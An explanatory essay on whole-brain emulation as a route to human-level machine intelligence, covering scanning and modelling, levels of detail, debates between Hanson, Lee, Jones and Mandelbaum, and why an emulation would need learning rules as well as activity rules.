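# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-level machine intelligence, and why an emulation would have to learn

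## What a brain emulation is and what it would copy

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed method of scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Science fiction writers usually call this uploading. Nobody has yet done it for a human or any other animal. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they drew up after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007.

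Whole-brain emulation interests people partly because it could lead to human-level machine intelligence. A faithful working copy of a human brain ought to be able to do whatever the person could do, and supporters add that its builders would need to know only how the brain's parts behave, not how they produce thought. But a brain's connections change as it learns, and a scan records them at a single moment.

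### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that passes on signals. It collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output down another fibre, the axon, which usually branches many times. The output consists of spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), human cortical neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest, and some reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

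Signals cross from one neuron to another at synapses. When a spike arrives, the axon typically releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which pushes the receiving neuron towards firing (an excitatory synapse) or away from it (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, meaning the size of the electrical response that a given input produces in the receiving cell. The connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes neurons that receive signals from thousands of partners and send signals to thousands, many of them far away in the brain.

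Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine act more broadly. They change how large numbers of neurons respond or learn, often for seconds to hours, and can do so without altering any structure visible under a standard microscope. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and expected biologists to find more.

The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, but both are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind the neuron figure and concluded that the true number is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. The synapse figure comes from a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The most precise synapse count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer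 sheet. A total of 170 trillion would leave about 6 trillion for everything else, including the cerebellum, which holds some 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons. Estimates for the whole brain go up to 1,000 trillion, so 170 trillion may well be too low.

The memo estimates that storing one brain would take about 2 petabytes, at roughly 100 bits per synapse, which is enough to record the neurons it connects and its strength, type and position. The properties of the neurons add less than 1%. By this estimate, almost all the data in a copy would describe synapses, which are also what learning changes.

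### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

With present methods, a scan at this resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, and image each slice with an electron microscope. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it also lets researchers label particular proteins. Participants in the 2007 workshop thought a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres necessary, which for a whole human brain comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ image points. Each of the large human samples that researchers have imaged so far is about a cubic millimetre, or one-millionth of a brain.

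Software does most of the translation. It has to line up the slices, trace each cell's membrane from one slice to the next, find the synapses and sort the neurons into types. It must then estimate the numbers that a model of each part needs, such as the strength of a synapse or the density of a neuron's ion channels (the pores that let electric current in and out of the cell). The result is a database of parts, which can be run once it is combined with a mathematical model of how those parts behave. Zanichelli and colleagues add a task before the scan, which is to record activity in living brains. Modellers need these recordings to set the many numbers that images alone can't determine, and to check the finished model.

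A brain model on its own has nothing to sense or move, so the roadmap links it to two other programs. The brain emulator sends motor signals to a body simulator, which moves virtual muscles and returns sensations, while an environment simulator supplies the surroundings. A robot could replace the virtual body and world. Short runs might work with very little of this, but long ones probably would not, since sensory or motor deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

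Some learned control of the body resides in the spinal cord, so a scan of the brain alone would miss it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a generic cord might adapt to the emulated brain, which requires that the emulation can learn. The adjustment could take as long as rehabilitation after an injury (months of the emulation's own time), and the simulated body would be practically paralysed until then.

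### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means getting one machine to reproduce the low-level operations of another. An emulation of a brain reproduces the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail, and the outward results follow from that, whereas a simulation just matches some of those results.

The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. The state changes by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain's output depends on the state. A model has its own state X and rule F. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

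Requiring an emulation's outputs to match the original brain's exactly would be too strict. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation behaves in a way the original might have.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since many different inner workings could have produced the same pages.

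In practice, models fall between the two, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade them on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the treatment of neuromodulators, and plasticity. Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change its synapses, neurons or wiring through its own activity, and its scale runs from a static network to one whose connections grow and disappear. Only a model at the far end counts as what they call a minimal brain emulation, and even then it is only a candidate, because a model can meet this definition without being accurate. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay for general readers from Asimov Press, also lists activity-driven changes in wiring as essential, and adds that no existing model has all the components it lists.

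By that standard, a model that runs with its wiring frozen is not an emulation. But the term is used more loosely, and most so-called brain emulations to date have frozen wiring. Here, "fixed-wiring emulation" means one that keeps the connections and their long-term strengths as scanned, and "learning emulation" means one that lets them change with experience.

### Levels of detail and criteria for success

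The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. Level 1 is a set of abstract information-processing modules, much like classic artificial intelligence programs. Levels 2 and 3 deal in brain regions and in the average activity of groups of neurons. The next three received most of the workshop's attention:

- Level 4, the spiking neural network, represents the firing of neurons, together with the momentary state of their synapses.
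- Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the cell membrane, with its ion channels, currents and voltages. Models at this level usually divide each neuron into many small compartments.
- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of a cell's chemistry, in each compartment.

Level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, and the remaining levels cover protein complexes, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions. A modeller working at a more detailed level needs less insight into what the parts are for but much more computing power.

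In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about cruder models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll reflects expert opinion at a small meeting, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unresolved which biological details matter. A given level suffices only if larger or slower processes can be predicted without modelling every smaller or faster one, a condition known as scale separation. Computers meet this condition, since a programmer can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling the currents inside it, but turbulent fluids do not.

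Learning makes the choice of level harder. According to the 2026 memo, long-term learning depends on cellular machinery that includes gene expression and the making of new proteins. The roadmap's list adds these only at level 7, so an emulation at levels 4 to 6 would have to replace that machinery with a simpler rule that has the same effect.

Sandberg and Bostrom also list criteria for success, in ascending order. Criteria 1 and 2 require an inventory of parts, a complete scan, and a database that joins them. Criterion 3 requires basic brain activity of the right kind, such as a recognisable state of sleep or waking. Criterion 4, the "species generic" emulation, requires the full range of behaviour typical of the species and its full learning capacity. Criterion 5 requires the emulation of a particular individual. Its activity must resemble that of the scanned brain more than that of any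 other brain, and it must keep most of the individual's memories and skills. The sixth group concerns filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original, and the roadmap largely leaves it aside.

For human-level machine intelligence, criterion 4 matters most. A generic human mind that could learn any job would qualify, whether or not it had a particular person's memories. Criterion 5 becomes important if the aim is to preserve a person or to copy an expert whose training is already complete. An emulation with fixed wiring might partly meet criterion 5, since old memories and skills could survive in the scanned connections, and still fail criterion 4 entirely.

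### What a scan supplies and what it leaves out

A scan records a brain's state, but to run the model, its builders also need two kinds of rules for how one state leads to the next. The activity rule describes how a neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment, given the present wiring. The learning rule describes how activity and chemical signals change synapses, neurons and wiring.

In the notation used earlier, the two rules are parts of f. The state x has a fast part a, which holds the voltages and spikes, and a slow part w, which holds the connections and their long-term strengths. The activity rule gives a(t+1) from a(t), w(t) and the input. The learning rule gives w(t+1) from w(t), a(t) and the chemical signals present. A fixed-wiring emulation replaces the learning rule with w(t+1) = w(t), so it can follow the original only over periods when w would hardly have changed or when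 the change makes no difference.

Even the state would be only partly captured by a scan. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are small knobs on the dendrites. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of a spine's head correlates with the strength of its synapse, so strength is partly visible. But some synapses are silent because they lack a type of receptor they need to respond, and they look like the others in electron micrographs. Electron microscopy also reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell reacts.

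Activity in progress is also lost, probably along with whatever the person had in mind just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this tolerable. People have recovered with their identity intact after near-drowning in cold water, when their brain activity had stopped for a time.

Better molecular labelling could fill many of these gaps, but it would not directly supply the rules for activity and learning. For the activity rule, modellers can use equations that experimenters have tested for decades, although how much detail those equations need is still open. The learning rule is harder to determine because it describes change over time, and a destructive scan shows each brain only once. Imaging in living tissue can follow synapses for hours or days, as Fauth and colleagues explain, but it either covers only parts of a network or shows where synapses are without showing which neurons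 they join.

The changes themselves run at very different speeds.

| Kind of plasticity | What changes | Usual timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term synaptic change | How readily a synapse releases neurotransmitter after recent use | Under a second to seconds |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | The lasting strength of an existing synapse | Minutes to hours |
| Structural plasticity | Which synapses and branches exist, and so the connectome itself | Hours to weeks |

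For practical purposes, short-term change can be treated as part of the activity rule. It soon fades, and modellers usually handle it with one to three extra variables per synapse. The learning rule covers the two slower kinds of change. The boundary between them is rough, and Fauth and colleagues cite experiments in which new synapses appeared within minutes of stimulation. Stronger synapses also tend to survive longer, so a rule for strengths that left out wiring would be incomplete.

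## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

The activity rule and the learning rule are both local: what a neuron or synapse does next depends on its own state and the signals that reach it. That is why supporters of emulation think people could copy a brain without understanding it. Their argument exists in several versions, which come to roughly this:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce human-level intelligence.
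2. Everything in a brain's activity that affects behaviour is computable, which means that a computer with enough time and memory could work it out.
3. A brain consists of parts that follow local rules.
4. At some level of detail, people can measure the parts and their connections, model the rules accurately enough, and run the model on a computer they could actually build.
5. A model with the right parts, connections and rules will behave as the whole brain does.
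6. People could therefore build a machine with human-level intelligence by copying a brain, without knowing how the parts produce that intelligence.

The human brain is proof that matter can be intelligent, so proponents only have to show that the same processes could run on different hardware. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which combines several claims about biology and engineering.

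### From Moravec to Hanson

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave an early version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time, and tests each layer's simulation before removing the tissue. A year later the computer scientist Ralph Merkle examined what it would take to image and analyse a whole human brain. Merkle attended the 2007 Oxford workshop, as did Robin Hanson, an economist who had been writing about the economics of uploads since 1994. The workshop's roadmap listed the technologies that emulation would require and stated its assumptions. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) described the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

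In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gave philosophers a version of the argument with three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and an emulation would be at least as intelligent as an average human. He supports the first by noting that every other organ appears to be a system of parts that obey laws. He supports the second partly by arguing that a computer can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could simulate a brain that way if all else failed. The third is true almost by definition, because he counts something as an emulation only if it approximately reproduces human behaviour.

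Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Roger Penrose, a physicist, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that engineers might build machines that use the same processes. Artificial intelligence would then still be possible, but if Penrose were right, running a brain on an ordinary computer would fail. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He also doubts that emulation alone would lead beyond the human level, since making an emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the person it copies.

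In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated emulation as one of several routes to machines that far exceed people. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book led by Katja Grace, lists the others, including ordinary artificial intelligence and biological enhancement. Grace compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it, and thought success might therefore come as an abrupt jump. Paul Christiano, a participant, partly agreed but pointed to a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. As neuroscientists learn more, they could make emulations cheaper to run, or others could use the principles to build a different kind of AI. He thought this made emulation proper somewhat less likely.

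Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". To make them, people scan a brain, run a model with the same connections, train it for a job and copy it a million times. This economy would need ems that can learn, because otherwise they couldn't be trained.

### How much understanding a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of cortex is laid out and how it responds to signals, from functional understanding, which explains why it is laid out that way. In principle, a team could know every detail of a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence or consciousness. Suppose the brain joins separate features into one concept by making neurons oscillate in step. If the oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate model of those neurons and connections will oscillate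 too, even if its builders have never heard of the theory.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that building an emulation would require some functional understanding of the brain. Builders need theories to decide which data to collect, and they need to know something about the brain's large-scale behaviour to tell whether the emulation is working. More biologically detailed models also usually have more parameters to set.

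Even if a brain can be copied without understanding how the whole works, the builders would still need to know a good deal about neurons and synapses, because no scan records everything. A team that doesn't know which proteins affect the strength of a synapse, for example, has to label them all or guess. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to pick up the necessary knowledge along the way, by measuring, modelling and testing partial emulations in turn, and to end up far short of a full theory of the mind.

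### What the roadmap assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom follow the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who thinks that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that could prove them wrong. Their argument depends mostly on five of their assumptions. They spell out a possible refutation only for scale separation, but refutations for the other four are not hard to work out.

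| Assumption | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in the brain's activity that affects behaviour | A process that shapes behaviour and that no computer can calculate closely enough |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to know the parts and their interactions, not the workings of the whole | Parts that nobody can model without first knowing what they are for |
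| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out finer detail | Evidence that finer detail alters behaviour at every such level |
| Component tractability | People can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately | Parts that keep departing from the models, however much data experimenters collect |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could build can run the model | A minimum level of detail that requires more computing power than anyone could supply |

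Some neuroscientists deny that the brain is computable. Miguel Nicolelis argues that the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the 2007 workshop, responded in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He saw no evidence for the claim and thought that much of how the brain works makes it more predictable. For example, it sends spikes in bursts, and redundant groups of neurons carry the same message. Being nonlinear and unpredictable also doesn't rule out simulation. Weather is both, and computers simulate it every day. They can't predict exactly what the weather will be next month, but an emulation only has to behave in a way the original might have.

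Simulation tractability is easier to doubt. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) argued that people can know all of a system's parts and the rules they follow and still be unable to compute what the system will do. His example was protein folding. Biologists know a protein's amino acid sequence and much of the chemistry that acts on it, but he expected that even the most powerful computers probably would not be able to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Within ten years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was predicting the shapes of many proteins accurately. Lee had relied on a proof that folding is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known for solving every case. Such proofs concern the worst cases, which living cells don't have to solve to fold their proteins.

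AlphaFold is only a partial answer to him, though. It learned from known structures to predict a protein's final shape, without modeling how the protein folds. In the terms used here it is a simulation, so it shows that people can sometimes predict a complicated system by a shortcut, but not that they can do so by copying its parts.

### Lasers, turbulence and brains

The other assumptions depend most on scale separation, because it determines which parts builders have to model and how much computing the model needs. Lasers have scale separation. Inside a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but the light settles into a limited number of patterns, called modes. Physicists can accurately predict how the modes grow and fade using equations that don't represent individual atoms.

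Turbulent fluids have no gap between scales at which a modeller can safely stop adding detail, because small eddies affect large ones and there are eddies of every size in between. Sandberg and Bostrom say that predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating the entire microscale. That is too strong as a general claim, because engineers routinely estimate averages, such as the drag on a wing, without following every eddy. But averages would be of little use for reproducing a particular memory.

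Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where a brain might have such a gap. One is the synapse, where a simple model of the effects on signals and synaptic strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Another possible gap is between single molecules and their concentrations. They think it less likely that modellers could ignore individual neurons and treat minicolumns (small vertical groups of cells in the cortex) as the units. They cite Houweling and Brecht (2008), who found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision. This finding gives reason to doubt models that average over many neurons, but it doesn't show that a model must include anything smaller than a neuron.

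The same condition applies to time, and learning makes it harder to meet. Koene points out that whether a synapse grows stronger depends on the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it joins. A strengthened synapse can last for years, but the timing differences are measured in milliseconds. A modeller who smoothed out the spikes to save computing power might reproduce a network's average activity quite well and still get its learning wrong.

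### Hanson's argument from signal processing

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a suitable level exists. Hanson gives a reason to expect one in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a 2011 blog post responding to an earlier post by Lee. Lee had argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. A computer's designers specify which details matter, but nobody has done this for the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out. Lee expected their small errors to grow until the model failed, as errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

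Hanson agrees that no person designed the brain but holds that evolution did. Brains evolved to process signals, which requires maintaining a particular relation between inputs and outputs. Any physical device has vastly more degrees of freedom (ways its state can vary) than that relation involves, and it would work badly if stray changes in temperature or chemistry affected its signals. A good signal processor therefore keeps its signals largely separate from the rest of its physical state, a property Hanson calls decoupling. The weather was neither designed nor evolved to process signals, so nothing has kept its large-scale patterns separate from its small-scale ones. If Hanson is right, an emulator has to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them.

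Hanson offers two pieces of evidence. About 200,000 people already had artificial ears, which work without simulating the biology of an ear. Brains also keep working after a knock on the head, or when drugs interfere with their neurotransmitters. People on moderate doses can still do most of what most jobs require, and he thinks an emulation that worked as well as a mildly drugged human would be good enough to transform the economy.

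Lee replied that Hanson had changed his position, and that finding out which signals matter means understanding how the brain works. Lee argued that engineers made artificial ears without scanning natural ones because they already knew what an ear does and had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity. Hanson answered that builders need decent models of each type of cell, not of the brain. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that nobody has to know why those cells produce the results they do at higher levels of organisation.

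Lee is right that artificial ears show only that engineers can replace an organ whose function they know, not that they can copy one without knowing its function. But Hanson's narrower claim still holds, because understanding a type of neuron is a much smaller task than understanding a mind. His evidence from drugs is weaker than he suggests. A person who has taken a drug still has a working dopamine system, though a somewhat disturbed one, so people's tolerance of drugs doesn't show that a modeller could leave dopamine out.

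In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, another blog post, Hanson uses the same idea to compare emulation with ordinary AI. Ordinary AI requires understanding the whole brain well enough to build a substitute for it, while emulation requires understanding only brain cells that well. Much of a cell's complexity serves to keep it alive and defend it, so a model can leave that out and reproduce only how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal states and sends signals out. Hanson bet that this would prove simpler to model than a brain. Ordinary AI has since advanced much further than emulation, which counts against the bet, although it doesn't show how complicated neurons are.

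David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem measured how large an artificial neural network has to be to do what a single neuron does, as Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* explains. They trained networks to reproduce, at millisecond resolution, the output of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex. This took a deep network of five to eight layers, according to the abstract quoted in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*. When the team removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

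A neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network, but a model of its signalling can still be far smaller than a model of its full biochemistry. That favours Hanson's argument, although the networks copied a model of a neuron, not a living one. They also learned only the activity rule, which is how the neuron turns inputs into outputs. In Hanson's description, a cell's job also includes changing its internal states, and those changes include learning, which was not tested.

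### Whether evolution keeps functions separate

The physicist Richard Jones denies that evolution would have produced the separation Hanson expects. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Jones says that engineers designed chips to keep their digital logic separate from their physics, but that a brain has no such clean layer. Its signals continually remodel its physical structure by changing connections and synaptic strengths. Because molecules make these changes by altering their shape, Jones concludes that the molecule, not the neuron, is the brain's basic unit of information processing.

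Hanson answers that evolution uses modules too, as the existence of organs shows. He adds that engineers have built replacements for some body parts, so working through molecules does not make a thing impossible to model more simply. He also points out that engineers already make chips in which signals remodel the hardware, called FPGAs, whose internal connections can change after manufacture. But an FPGA's designers wrote down the procedure that changes its connections, whereas nobody has written down the brain's corresponding procedure, its learning rule.

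Other critics accept that biology has modules but argue that they are much less strictly separated than those in engineered systems. Engineers have to keep functions apart so that different people can build, test and repair them. Evolution works without this constraint, and in living things one part often serves several functions while one function is spread across many parts. Adrian Thompson produced an extreme example when he used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell tones apart, using a ten-by-ten grid of cells on an FPGA. The finished circuit worked, and although some of its cells had no connection to the part that distinguished the tones, it performed worse when Thompson held those cells at a constant value. The circuit relied on physical effects in the silicon that don't appear in a wiring diagram.

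Thompson's circuit shows that selection does not always keep signals separate from the rest of a system. It is an extreme case, though. Brains have to keep working during fevers, hunger and injury, so selection should eliminate circuits that depend on very delicate effects. Hanson's argument is best read as a reason to expect some separation. A modeller can't use it to determine whether a particular molecule belongs to the signal or to the background, and a molecule with several functions may belong to both.

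### Mandelbaum's critique and Hanson's reply

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, criticized a narrower proposal, copying only the connectome. Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, where he picked out three claims and called two true but long known and the third false.

Mandelbaum argues first that a connectome leaves out things that matter to the mind. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulation can affect every neuron and synapse. Neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Testosterone affects aggression, and drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that the functions that make up a mind may depend on processes below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. He thinks this would spoil the appeal of emulation, because the lower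 the level, the more its builders would need to know.

Hanson says that everyone in the field has known this for decades, and that most expected the connections alone to be insufficient. The roadmap supports him, since levels 5 and 6 on its scale include neuromodulation and neurotransmitters. Mandelbaum also conflates needing more data and computing with needing more insight into the whole brain. A model with more chemistry requires more data and computing, which both men agree would delay emulation. It does not require more insight into the whole brain, and the finer levels on the roadmap's scale need less. Mandelbaum's objection is still sound against anyone who proposes to copy only the wiring, and it is directly relevant to what an emulation could do.

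Mandelbaum considers three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. On two of them, the higher-order thought theory and the global workspace theory, a state is conscious because of the role it plays, so a computer could in principle have conscious states. On the third, which he calls the biological theory, consciousness depends on the specific machinery of living brains. Block defends this theory with experiments in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four letters from whichever row is cued, but without a cue they can name only three or four in total. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters although they can report only a few, which would mean that consciousness is more than availability for report.

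Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory. Hanson agrees that nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Neither the theory nor the experiment implies that an emulation would be any worse at mathematics or carpentry, and neither do Mandelbaum's doubts about survival. An emulation with no experiences, or with a very different temperament from the person scanned, might not be that person. That would give anyone hoping for immortality reason to worry, but an employer would care about temperament only if it affected the work.

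The claim that Hanson calls false would link consciousness to capability. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something may involve feeling a certain way. An emulation that felt nothing might then have no motives, and perhaps no real beliefs either, because beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action. Such emulations would be "giant calculators" that did nothing on their own. Hanson replies that an emulation by definition behaves as the original person would, so employers could train, pay and supervise it in the usual way, which has never required them to know whether their workers' motives are real.

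A former student of Mandelbaum's objected under Hanson's post that this misses the point, because Mandelbaum expects a copy of the connectome to act differently from the original, not to act like a person while feeling nothing. He imagines a copy that is a "sickly sloth" although the original was full of energy. The student has read the paper correctly, and Hanson's definition can't settle the matter, because calling a model an emulation does not make it behave like one. Yet if the copy were sluggish, the simplest explanation would be that it had no dopamine or hormones. Mandelbaum gives no reason to expect that a copy with these chemicals, and all their effects on neurons, would behave differently from the original. His argument about motivation therefore adds little to his argument about chemistry.

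### Which details matter

In its most general form, the argument for copying a brain depends little on biology. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that an exact material copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion for success, except perhaps being the same person. A simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly do nearly as well. If brains are physical and computable, some model of a brain must work, and emulation is possible in principle. But a model that includes everything doesn't require its builders to decide what to leave out. Nobody could scan a brain in that much detail or run the resulting model, and an engineer can't infer from the argument whether a smaller model could omit hormones or the growth of new synapses.

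Koene told Muehlhauser that the 2008 roadmap was not really a roadmap, because it deals mostly with recording the brain's structure and little with system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. He cites as an example Ted Berger, who built a prosthesis for the hippocampus (a region needed for forming memories) by fitting equations to its input and output spikes. Koene's plan is to divide the whole brain into pieces small enough for this treatment, which would require an enormous amount of recording from living tissue. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. It adds that nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution. Identifying learning rules would require even longer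 recordings, since experimenters would have to record both a change in a component and its cause.

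## The argument that a copied brain must go on learning

Those long recordings are necessary only because an emulation needs learning rules to work. People's work depends on things they learned last year, last week or ten minutes ago, and the brain stores these by changing its connections. An emulation whose connections never changed would have the person's knowledge from the day of the scan but would retain nothing it encountered afterwards.

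### The argument step by step

Two equations are enough to state this exactly. Earlier, x stood for the brain's whole state and a for its activity. From here on, x means the activity alone, including the brief synaptic changes that fade within seconds, and w means the connections and their long-term strengths. Then:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), w(t), I(t))

w(t+1) = G(x(t), w(t), m(t))

Here I stands for sensory input, m for the neuromodulators present, F for the activity rule and G for the learning rule. A fixed-wiring emulation runs F and sets G to "no change".

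Sandberg and Bostrom trace this split to Eduardo Caianiello, who in 1961 wrote "neuronic" equations for firing and separate "mnemonic" equations for synaptic weights. He assumed that learning is so slow compared with firing that a modeller can treat the weights as constant while calculating the activity, and he called this the adiabatic learning hypothesis.

That hypothesis partly justifies fixed wiring for short runs. If w drifts by about ε per second, a frozen copy is wrong by roughly εT after T seconds, which could be very little after an hour. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that in realistic models voltage, calcium and conductance interact at each synapse, which makes the two sets of equations hard to separate. A small average error can also include the one change that matters. Learning a new colleague's name alters only a tiny fraction of w, but a copy without that alteration doesn't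 know the name.

The argument against fixed wiring then runs as follows:

1. Human-level work requires people to acquire new knowledge and skills and still have them hours, months or years later.
2. A brain keeps these things in w, because x does not last.
3. A fixed-wiring emulation never changes w.
4. It therefore loses whatever it has picked up once its activity moves on.
5. So it cannot do the full range of human-level work.

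Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 is hard for supporters of emulation to deny, because their method depends on it. They accept losing the brain's activity in a scan because people have recovered after their brain activity had stopped. If old memories survive without activity, they must be stored in the brain's structure, and new ones must somehow be stored there too. The roadmap also predicts that a scanned person would lose memories of the time just before the scan, presumably because they had not yet left a lasting trace. With G switched off, the emulation would likewise lose its memories of everything after the scan.

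Premise 1 is easier to dispute. Plenty of useful work takes a few minutes and teaches the worker nothing, and some machines do much longer work without any change to their weights.

### Three claims about learning

People who say an emulation must learn may mean any of three things. We can distinguish them by dividing w into c, the list of which neurons connect to which, and s, the strengths of those connections.

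Sandberg and Bostrom accept the most modest claim, that an emulation must change s. They write that without any synaptic change, it would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new lasting memories. (Patients with this condition provide some of the best evidence, which the next section covers.) Working memory, which holds a phone number while someone dials it, might survive because it may consist of self-sustaining patterns of firing in the prefrontal cortex. Some priming and habituation, in which an earlier stimulus changes the response to a later one, might also survive because they plausibly depend on short-lived chemical changes. But Sandberg and Bostrom say that long-term memory requires changes in the strength of synapses "and possibly connectivity", which leaves the next claim open.

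The claim is that an emulation must also change c, by growing new connections and removing old ones. One reason to believe this is that a brain's wiring is sparse. By the usual figures, the average neuron has about 2,000 outgoing synapses, and there are more than 40 million ordered pairs of neurons for every existing synapse. A model that adjusts only the scanned synapses can never directly link two unconnected neurons, although it can strengthen a path between them that runs through others.

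The difference between changing c and changing s depends partly on how the modeller records connections. A modeller could list every possible connection, give the absent ones a strength of zero, and treat growth as an increase from zero. For a whole brain, that list would take far too much memory, but most pairs of neurons are too far apart to connect soon, so a list limited to near neighbours would be much shorter. In practice, then, the claim is that a list of only the synapses found in the scan is too short.

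Artificial neural networks are evidence against the claim that learning requires new connections. Most of them learn a great deal by changing the weights of a fixed set of connections. This works partly because their designers connect the units densely from the start, so almost any useful connection already exists and only needs a larger weight. Whether the brain's existing synapses would be enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how long the emulation has to run. According to the studies that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, some spines in the adult brain appear and disappear within hours or days, and dendrites gain and lose branch tips over months, but most spines last for many months. An emulation that changed only the strengths of its synapses might get through a working week but do badly at learning a profession.

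The boldest claim is that the learning program is what matters, meaning G together with F and the rough layout a brain has at birth. If so, builders could start from an infant-like w and let the emulation grow up, without ever copying an adult. Alan Turing similarly proposed in 1950 building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. In support of the claim, every adult skill came from a newborn brain, its learning and its surroundings. The genome is also far too small to list an adult's synapses, a point that others have built into an argument about how simple the learning algorithms must be. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention that efficiently simulating the cortex's microcircuits and learning rules could help artificial intelligence, because the result might serve as a general learning system.

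Starting from infancy would demand more of G than starting from an adult. An adult copy begins with decades of learning already in w, so a slightly wrong learning rule would spoil only what it learned afterwards, whereas an infant copy would have to learn everything with that rule, and early errors would affect all later learning. G would also have to cover development, when brains grow and prune connections on a much larger scale than in adulthood. At human speed, the process would take about twenty years and require something like a family.

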